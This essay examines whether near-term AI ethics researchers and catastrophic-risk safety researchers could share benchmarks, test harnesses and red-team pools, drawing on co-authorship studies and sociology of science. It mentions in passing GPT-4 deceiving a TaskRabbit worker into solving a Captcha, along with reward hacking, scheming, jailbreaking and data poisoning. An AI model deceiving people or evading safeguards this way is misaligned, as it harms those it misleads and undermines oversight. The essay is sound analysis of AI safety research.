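# Can near-term harm researchers and catastrophic risk researchers share evaluation infrastructure?

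## Who are the two communities, and what do they disagree about?

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) comes mostly from two communities. Near-term harm researchers, whose field is usually called AI ethics, study harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and the exploitation of the workers who label training data. Catastrophic risk researchers, who are part of the AI safety community, study how AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Both communities test AI systems and need access to models that only a few companies can grant. They compete for money and government attention, and some members of each think the other's priorities are wrong.

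### Near-term harm researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. These origins shape how its researchers explain failures. If a hiring program rejects more women than men, they look beyond the code to the records used to train it and the institution that chose to use it. They therefore propose regulation and giving affected people a say in design, as well as technical fixes.

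The field's two main conferences, both founded in 2018, are the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts all 1,770 papers from the two conferences by the risks described in their titles and abstracts. Discrimination, toxicity and exclusion are the most common risks, and bias in automated decisions is the most common single topic. Other papers cover the recourse people have against such decisions, or the effects of algorithmic management on workers.

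A typical test is the bias audit. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as an example of research on algorithmic bias. Buolamwini and Gebru ran commercial face-analysis programs on photographs of people with lighter and darker skin, then compared error rates between groups. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, which a single accuracy figure for everyone would have hidden. Such an audit needs images labeled by group, a rule for counting errors and a way to query the product.

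### Catastrophic risk researchers

This community began largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* starts its history with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their worries into problems engineers could experiment on. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a loophole. Another was scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks too large or too hard for people to check directly.

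Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Transformer reports that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to assemble their 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and various individuals. Much of the discussion happens in preprints and on the forum LessWrong, partly because researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years see little point in waiting months for reviewers.

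Catastrophic risk researchers typically ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether it behaves well only while it is being observed, and whether people could still correct it if it misbehaved. These questions are only part of AI safety. The most common category among the safety papers was faulty design and specification, which includes poor modelling choices, overfitting and unreliable benchmarks. Many people who work on "safety" in this sense have no particular stake in arguments about extinction.

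The characteristic test among catastrophic risk researchers is the dangerous-capability evaluation, in which testers give a model a task that would matter in a disaster and see how far it gets. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites a well-known case from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. When prompted in the right way, the model could trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A test like this is meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do, and one success may be enough to cause concern, whereas a bias audit compares averages over many cases.

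Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how this community forms and passes on its ideas in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnographic study in the journal First Monday. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, their evidence comes from four sites: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To illustrate how people enter the community, they describe an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models while still reading safety papers on those forums. The same community thus supplies the student's reading, career advice and research problems.

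A funder's own figures fit this account. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey that asked respondents to name, without prompting, the four main influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the funder supported. University groups came up most often, at 25%, then the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, at 20%. The funder had an interest in finding that it had influence, but the result is harder to dismiss because respondents were not prompted.

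*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to warn that a community that relies on trust and reputation may become a monoculture and stop noticing its shared assumptions. The warning is reasonable, but Ahmed and colleagues did not study near-term harm researchers in comparable depth, so their work cannot show which community is more closed. How an idea spreads also does not determine whether it is true.

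### What evaluation infrastructure is

Evaluation infrastructure is what testing depends on, apart from the researcher's own question. It has six main parts.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing models | Questions about people of different backgrounds, with a count of the stereotyped answers |
| Dataset | A collection of material from which researchers build tests | Photographs of faces with labels for skin tone and sex |
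| Test harness | Software that runs test items on a model and records and scores the answers | A program that puts the same thousand questions to ten models overnight |
| Results repository | A store of past scores and, ideally, of the answers behind them | A public database that shows how each model did on each item |
| Red-team pool | A group of people available to red-team different systems | A roster of chemists, security specialists and native speakers of several languages |
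| Access arrangement | The terms on which outsiders may test a model | A contract that admits testers before a model's release |

Red-teaming means trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its faults. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that testers first specify a "threat model", which describes the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and then play that attacker. A stalker and a would-be poisoner have different goals, so the two communities would write different threat models. They might still use the same software and login, and some of the same people. Third-party evaluators, which test models they did not build, already rely on such arrangements. One of them is METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models.

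The two communities also complain about some of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers in both collections on inflated benchmark scores, test items that leak into training data, and unsuitable metrics. Near-term harm researchers came to these problems through concerns about fairness, while safety researchers came to them through concerns about robustness, misuse and models that nobody can control.

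### The 2023 pause letter

The disagreement reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. This open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and by 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. To support the claim that advanced AI poses profound risks, its first footnote cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

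The four objected within days, in a statement that Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute published on 31 March (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but argued that alarm about imagined "powerful digital minds" drowned these out. They blamed longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They also said the letter ignored three kinds of harm: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

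The accusation is slightly overstated, because the letter does ask whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and whether people should automate away all jobs. But it presents these as future choices, alongside a question about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and it doesn't mention the workers or the data. In its FAQs, also dated 31 March, the institute replied that discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour were "deeply concerning" and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". It cited its support for the European Union's AI Act as evidence.

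### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Roytburg and Miller call this objection the "Distraction Argument". It holds that talent, funding and attention are finite, so devoting them to an improbable disaster leaves less for people whom AI systems are already hurting, many of them in marginalised groups. Writing in Scientific American, Bender and Alex Hanna contrast wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software with the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

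The argument assumes that concern for one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other. Alarm about extinction could also make people warier of AI in general. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the assumption on the public in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

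Headlines about existential risk raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower belief that AI could cause immediate harm. That belief also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by less in the third, where the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Across all groups in the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

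One result gives the critics some support. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third study, with more participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that was indistinguishable from zero. A modest distraction effect is still possible, but these experiments provide little evidence for one.

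The experiments also measure public concern, which is only part of what the critics have in mind. Participants saw a handful of headlines rather than months of coverage. They could rate both dangers as serious without having to choose between them, whereas a foundation with one grant to give, or a student choosing a thesis, has to pick. The experiments therefore leave open whether catastrophic risk research draws money and researchers away from present harms. If anything, public sympathy favours the near-term side. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

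### Breadth, evidence and responsibility

Catastrophic risk researchers complain in turn that calls for justice or inclusivity are too broad for an engineer to build into a model, an argument that Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument". The complaint has some merit, since a test needs a scoring rule and "justice" does not specify one. But it fits the 2023 exchange poorly. Gebru and colleagues asked for a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, which an inspector could check. The pause letter called for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and Mitchell objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's FAQs suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. Near-term harm researchers often address their proposals to legislators and employers, so an engineer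 looking for a change to the training code may wrongly think the proposals are vague.

The two communities have a harder time agreeing on evidence. Near-term harm researchers can point to harms that have already happened, such as a wrongful arrest, but catastrophic risk researchers have to argue from what models do under artificial conditions, because no extinction has happened. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, describes how safety experiments make speculative risks tangible through "behavioral signatures, microcosms, existence proofs, and stress tests". An existence proof shows that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether disaster would follow.

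Critics doubt that the experimenters read such results neutrally. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language saw it too readily. These critics note that most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. They take the risk seriously but want stricter experiments.

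In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that when a possible catastrophe is large enough, little evidence should be needed to take the risk seriously. The two sides disagree about how much proof a warning needs before anyone acts on it. A better benchmark would not settle that, but it could narrow the dispute about what models can do.

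Gebru and colleagues hold that accountability lies with the builders of a system, never with the system itself, and that talk of digital minds shifts blame from companies to artefacts. The letter's signatories also wanted developers to be liable for harm, so the two sides are closer on responsibility in practice than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree more about who should make decisions. Both reject leaving them to "unelected tech leaders", but the letter calls for AI laboratories and independent experts to write safety protocols together, while Gebru and colleagues distrust academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley and want migrants, artists and gig workers to have a voice. A shared set of tests would reopen that argument over who chooses the questions.

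### Are there really two camps?

Several authors think that dividing researchers into two camps is harmful. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the usual labels conflate four things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These can be combined in many ways. For example, research on how today's welfare algorithms could entrench inequality for generations concerns present technology and distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that most of their own work falls roughly in this area and that the two-way split has led others to neglect it.

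They also show how the labels lead to bad arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Etzioni and Bostrom's actual disagreement was over whether work on the problem today was important and likely to help, and the survey was irrelevant to that question.

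In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, a 2024 paper that starts from the pause letter, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the binary false and find considerable goodwill on both sides. They warn that sorting people into opposed groups makes it easier to stereotype them and harder to compromise. They propose, among other things, testing contested claims empirically wherever possible, so that the results give both sides some common ground. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and would abolish the boundary. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether it concerns bias or bioterrorism.

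Some individuals also cross the divide between the two communities. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* lists Gebru and Google DeepMind researchers as signatories of the same statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who circulated the statement, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

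The criticism is right about beliefs, but the two labels are still a useful approximation because institutions are more sharply divided than opinions. The communities publish in different places and recruit by different routes, and most co-authorship stays within one community, as Roytburg and Miller's conference data show. Policy documents are split the same way. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety includes freedom from discrimination, with California's SB 1047, a bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other, so a developer who wanted to satisfy both would need two sets of tests.

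## How separate are they in practice?

Two studies have measured the gap between the communities in published research. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both report a wide separation, although some of it comes from how they sorted people and papers. Both also use "safety" in a broad sense that covers more than catastrophic risk.

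### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety, including FAccT and AIES. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to check the title and abstract of each match and discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

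Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify papers by community. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined. They then dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

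The study's main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It is calculated here as the share of ties that join two authors from the same community, which was 83.1%. Of the ties that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

These three numbers fit together exactly if the network contains only two groups. For each tie across the divide, there are then about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83%, stay on one side. Yet 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. The calculation cannot simply have left them out, because homophily would then be 100%. Under the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since any keyword in the joint paper would count towards both their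 labels. Presumably the calculation assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards.

Roytburg and Miller's figure of more than four in five collaborations counts ties between people who lean the same way, towards safety or ethics. About half of those people (51%) have matched keywords from both lists, so the paper's description of them as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is too strong. The result is closer to the view of Bristow and colleagues, who reject the idea of two distinct camps. The 51% is also rough, because one stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, and prolific authors have more chances to pick one up.

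The separation is still larger than chance would produce. If authors had chosen collaborators regardless of side, about 51% of ties would have stayed within a community. But the method builds in some of the difference, because it assigns a paper's keywords to everyone who wrote it. A sociologist who joins an engineer on two papers about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, is labelled a safety author, and their tie counts as one within safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this built-in similarity and makes the real network look more unusual than it is. It would be fairer to label each pair of collaborators using papers other than the ones they share.

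A second network linked papers that shared an author, and its homophily was lower, at 71.2%. Of the links involving a safety paper, 46.5% led to another safety paper and the rest led to an ethics paper. People who write safety papers evidently also write ethics papers, at least as the keywords define them.

### How many steps apart are they?

Homophily covers only direct collaboration. Roytburg and Miller measured distance by shortest path, the smallest number of co-authorships that connect two people. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Newman notes in *Who is the best connected scientist?* that a scientist can use such a path as a chain of introductions to a stranger.

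Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were connected. With shuffled labels the figure was 21.5%. The appendix gives the results for each kind of pair:

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The gap between the two communities is clearest at three steps, among people who work fairly close to one another. At five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics authors are thinly connected among themselves, so their distance from safety authors does not by itself show a divide between the fields. At seven steps, the connection rate for cross-community pairs is only one percentage point below the average for pairs within a community, and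 the difference is not statistically significant.

The 21.5% is also higher than it should be. Random labels should give roughly the average for all pairs, which is between 18% and 19% based on the five-step figures for groups of these sizes. The shuffle may also have labeled mixed authors, who probably have more ties than the others. If so, part of the shortfall comes from comparing the two pure groups with a network that includes the people who connect them.

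### Does the connection depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the communities are fragile, and that the two would lose touch if a small group of authors moved to other subjects. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. (The abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.)

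A test with shuffled labels undermines the claim that a small elite bridges the two communities. When the researchers assigned authors to the communities at random, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths between them. The actual split between safety and ethics adds only 1.7 percentage points. Almost any division of these authors into two groups would make a small elite look like the bridge, because the same people lie on most paths in the network.

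In a second comparison, Roytburg and Miller rewired the network at random while keeping each author's number of ties the same. The top 5% then carried a lower share of the paths, 77.0%, so real co-authorship is more concentrated than random co-authorship would be. This difference comes from how researchers form teams and would exist even without a dispute about AI risk.

The researchers then removed the best-connected authors. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. It fell slightly more with shuffled labels, from 86.4% to 47.5%, and further still in the rewired network. These figures, from their own table, contradict their claim that the drop "far outpaces" the decline in the randomised networks. They also stress that paths through the top 1% vanish once 100 authors are gone, but the top 1% is only about 46 people, and the figure also reaches zero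 in both randomised networks.

Concentration of this kind is ordinary in science. Newman found that, for scientists in a large physics archive, an average of 64% of the shortest paths to colleagues ran through just one of their collaborators. *What holds AI safety together?*, for which social science doctoral students analysed 200 AI safety papers, finds that fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation. But this group made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors, ranked by how many shortest paths ran through them.

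Even if some people lie on a large share of the shortest paths, the network would not necessarily break without them, since slightly longer routes may exist. *Collaboration in computer science* (2010) tested this for the whole discipline by deleting authors in order, starting with those who had the most collaborators. Without the top 1%, the largest connected group shrank only from 85% to 81% of all authors. It broke up after the removal of 12% to 15%, by which point the deletions had reached people with only about a dozen collaborators. Roytburg and Miller report no comparable test of whether safety and ethics authors would lose contact.

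Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 89.7%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. Well-connected authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between the fields. A funder who wants more joint research might reasonably start with them, but the study does not establish that contact between the fields would collapse if they left.

### What the keywords can miss

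Roytburg and Miller checked their keywords on 225 papers that they had sorted by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, with false positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model filtered out most of these false positives, and in a sample of 120 decisions it agreed with one human annotator 91% of the time and with the other 94%. However, the model only decided which papers stayed in the collection, so the labels still came from the keywords.

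Some of those keywords are very general. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a bias audit whose abstract mentions validation would count as a mixed paper. Only one of the list's eight headings concerns catastrophe. *What holds AI safety together?* uses papers chosen by hand, because its student team considered fixed criteria but worried that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. Choosing by hand has its own bias towards work that insiders already admire.

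Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they have not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. The study therefore covers only those catastrophic risk researchers who also submit to large conferences, so it could overstate or understate the gap between the two communities.

Another exclusion matters more for evaluation infrastructure. The language model had instructions to reject dataset papers that made no new contribution to ethics or safety, so the study could have left out a general-purpose test set that both communities use. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to shared tools, since researchers can use a benchmark for years without meeting the people who wrote it. The study helps show who might design a test together, but it provides little evidence about who already uses the same one.

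### Do they discuss each other's work?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the text of papers instead of the names at the top. In the revised version of their study, a language model read the papers in their collection of 3,550 and gave each two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Treating 3 or 4 as high produces four modes of engagement:

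| Mode | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field mainly to reject its approach | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sets the concerns of both fields side by side without discussing their disagreements | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the disagreements and looks for common work | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) | 59 |
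| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field in depth nor combines the two | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on face recognition errors usually has no reason to mention loss of control, but it counts toward the 95.4% if it doesn't. Under the scoring instructions, using the other field's topics or methods also does not count as engagement, so an ethics paper could borrow a technique from safety research and still get the lowest engagement score. Like the co-authorship study, this one could miss a good deal of shared infrastructure.

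The researchers checked the model's judgement on 272 papers: all 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rarer modes and a random 100 from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they were persuaded. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores are no longer an independent check on the model.

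The broad result, that most papers are disengaged, can hold despite this weakness. Each paper in the sample of 100 represents about 34 disengaged papers, so five missed cases would imply about 170 more engaged papers. That would be enough to double the engaged group, but more than 90% of papers would still be disengaged. The finer distinctions are less certain because bridging and confrontation differ only in the integration score, on which the human and machine judges agreed least.

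### Which side confronts the other?

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Some of these ethics papers argue that fears about loss of control are based on abilities that deployed AI systems often lack, and others repeat the distraction argument. Safety papers mentioned the other field more often, 40% against 25%, but most did so only in passing. They were also about twice as likely to mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing ethics researchers' views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that this reflects recent calls for safety research to pay more attention to society, a subject that ethics researchers have studied for years.

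The sources do not justify concluding that ethics researchers are hostile and safety researchers are merely inattentive. The ethics papers come from two conferences where criticizing other researchers' assumptions is a normal kind of contribution. The safety collection includes the output of technical laboratories but leaves out blog posts, including those on LessWrong, where a safety researcher would be likely to publish an attack on AI ethics. The totals are also small, with 26 confrontational papers on one side and six on the other.

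The two fields differ less in their interest in joint work. Among papers that refer to the other field, 4.8% of ethics papers and 5.4% of safety papers qualify as bridging. The fields' language has also grown more alike, mostly because safety abstracts have come to resemble ethics abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent change may be due to AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform.

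### Shared doubts about evaluation

The finding most relevant to shared infrastructure comes from the 163 papers that engage with the other field. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, read them in full and grouped the risks and remedies they discuss into 15 themes. The most common theme, what it takes for a safety claim to count as evidence, appeared in 53 of the 71 ethics papers and 70 of the 92 safety papers, or about three quarters of each. No human independently checked this coding, so the exact shares are provisional.

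In the examples from both fields, researchers doubt that a test measures what its designers intended. On the ethics side, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a complaint that many benchmarks never clearly define what they are supposed to measure. On the safety side, they cite work on probes, tools for reading a model's internal state. A probe meant to detect whether a statement is true may instead detect whether it contains a negation.

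Evaluation and benchmarking came up in 67% of coexistence papers, 49% of bridging papers and 34% of confrontational ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as an opportunity to turn coexistence into bridging. It may also mean that people can work on evaluation side by side without first settling their larger dispute, which could be enough for sharing test software.

On the technical side, however, none of the 59 bridging papers addresses adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly when someone designs inputs to make it fail. About 20% of disengaged papers do. At that rate, about 12 bridging papers would address it, a difference too large to put down to chance. None of the 32 confrontational papers addresses it either. The two fields meet much more often over whose values a system should follow. About 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers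 deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

However, the zero is partly a product of the scoring rules. The instructions include a similar case as an example of what doesn't count. A technical paper that combines a fairness measure with a robustness technique does not integrate the fields unless it explicitly treats them as the concerns of each field and connects them. Showing that poor robustness leads to discrimination is not enough on its own. Engineers seldom write about relations between research communities, so some joint technical work was probably classed as disengaged. Ethics conferences have begun to publish work on jailbreaking and on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The zero does show that the people who write about bringing the fields together are not the ones building defences against attack.

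Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five areas of joint work. The first two depend most directly on evaluation infrastructure:

1. **What evaluations can establish.** Researchers from both fields would write a joint account of the evidence that a claim about a system requires. Roytburg and Miller go a step further and propose a joint benchmark.
2. **Conflicts between safeguards.** A protection against one harm can cause another. For example, some methods for reducing toxic output have made models more biased against marginalised groups. Finding such conflicts means running tests from both fields on the same system and recording who bears the harm.
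3. **Open models.** Safety researchers worry that anyone can misuse a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Ethics researchers worry about who controls a closed model and who can afford it. The proposal is to look for technical answers that take both concerns into account.
4. **Many systems acting together.** Systems that are safe individually may collude, or fail at the same moment because they share components. Only six of the engaged papers discuss this.
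5. **Public oversight and competition.** Papers from both fields largely agree that racing between developers undermines precautions, but few develop the point together. Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that attempt bridging and in just one of the 21 ethics papers.

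## How can groups cooperate without agreeing?

Researchers in both communities doubt that AI tests measure what their designers intended, yet few discuss the other field's work in depth. Sociologists and historians of science have long studied groups in this position. Some of their research explains why neighbouring groups distinguish themselves from each other, and the rest describes groups that exchanged specimens, data or circuit designs for years while disagreeing about what those things meant.

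### Boundary-work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists separate science from everything else in practice, when jobs, grants or laws depend on it, whereas philosophers have repeatedly looked for a rule. In what he calls boundary-work, scientists publicly credit science with certain qualities so that a rival activity looks unscientific. He found three uses for it.

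Scientists can use boundary-work to expand their authority. John Tyndall, a physicist at London's Royal Institution, wanted public money and university places for science in Victorian Britain. The Church resisted because it held power over education. Engineers were an obstacle because many Britons credited the Industrial Revolution to self-taught craftsmen and saw no need to pay for research. Against the Church, Tyndall presented science as useful and empirical, and he encouraged an experiment, never run, in which the nation would pray for one hospital and then compare its death rates before and after. Against the engineers, he presented science as theoretical and pure, with a cultural value like that of Homer's *Iliad*. He argued that brewers knew from long experience what worked but could not explain why. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith for stressing whichever quality his opponent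 lacked, since science is both practical and theoretical.

Boundary-work can also expel rivals. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and their leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that phrenologists made claims too vague to refute, meddled in religion and appealed to public opinion over expert judgement. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and he failed to get a phrenological section into the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists nevertheless took over some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as one of them. A field can evidently use a rival's material while excluding the rival, so two groups that use common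 material are not necessarily cooperating.

The third use is to protect autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences resisted the controls by sharply distinguishing science from technology. It replied that universities produce basic knowledge and that most of the leaked technology had come from other sources, such as equipment purchases and espionage. But when the panel argued for research funding, it blurred that distinction by stressing how much American technology owed to basic science.

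Gieryn expected specialties within science to treat each other in the same way, and the dispute over AI supports this. Bender and Hanna, in their Scientific American article, dismissed as "junk science" much of the corporate research that people worried about extinction like to cite. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI, told CNN in May 2023 that the concerns of Gebru and other critics "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Hinton's remark is milder because he ranks the critics' concerns lower without calling them unscientific. The complaint that "justice" is too vague for an engineer to build into a model is closer to the anatomists' objection to Combe.

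Boundary-work can be self-interested and still correct, as it was for the anatomists, who had careers to protect but were right about skulls. People move these boundaries to suit their audience, which in Gieryn's cases usually controlled money, posts or legal powers. Hostile statements in the press are therefore weak evidence that two groups could not use the same test software. However, the groups could also fight over a shared benchmark. If a government accepted one set of tests as "AI safety testing", the people who had chosen the questions would gain the sort of authority that Tyndall wanted for physicists.

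### Boundary objects

In 1908 Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. She chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, use the museum's early decades to argue that people can work together successfully without consensus. The museum depended on groups that wanted very different things from the same dead animals:

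| Group | What they wanted | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Trappers | Money, hunting information, or an edible animal in exchange for a scientifically interesting one | Animals that were rare or hard to catch |
| Amateur naturalists | Time outdoors, a part in science and legitimacy for their conservation work | Specimens, with notes on where and when they had caught them |
| Alexander | A record of California's wildlife before it disappeared | Money, daily management and more than 20,000 specimens |
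| Grinnell | Evidence of how changing environments drive evolution | The research programme and the collecting rules |
| University administrators | Prestige and donations | A place on campus |

Grinnell wanted to compare animals from the same places over many decades, so he had to know exactly where each specimen had lived and which other species lived there. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat". Grinnell and his colleagues turned the specimens and field notes into lists of species for each location, and the lists into maps. They then compared these with maps of environmental conditions to work out what stopped a species from spreading. A wrong label would spoil every later step.

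Grinnell therefore took as much care with paperwork as with animals. Collectors had to number everything from an expedition in a single series, including nests and roadkill. They had to record the altitude and county of each capture and write full notes even on details that seemed worthless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. His instructions even covered punctuation. An amateur could follow all this without knowing any evolutionary theory, which Star and Griesemer think is why it worked. The rules covered how to collect but not why, so differences of belief about evolution seldom came up.

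The rules also had to be tolerable to trappers. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls, and that the extra care she demanded in skinning annoyed them. Grinnell needed rules this strict for the animals to be useful to him, but much stricter rules would have brought him fewer animals.

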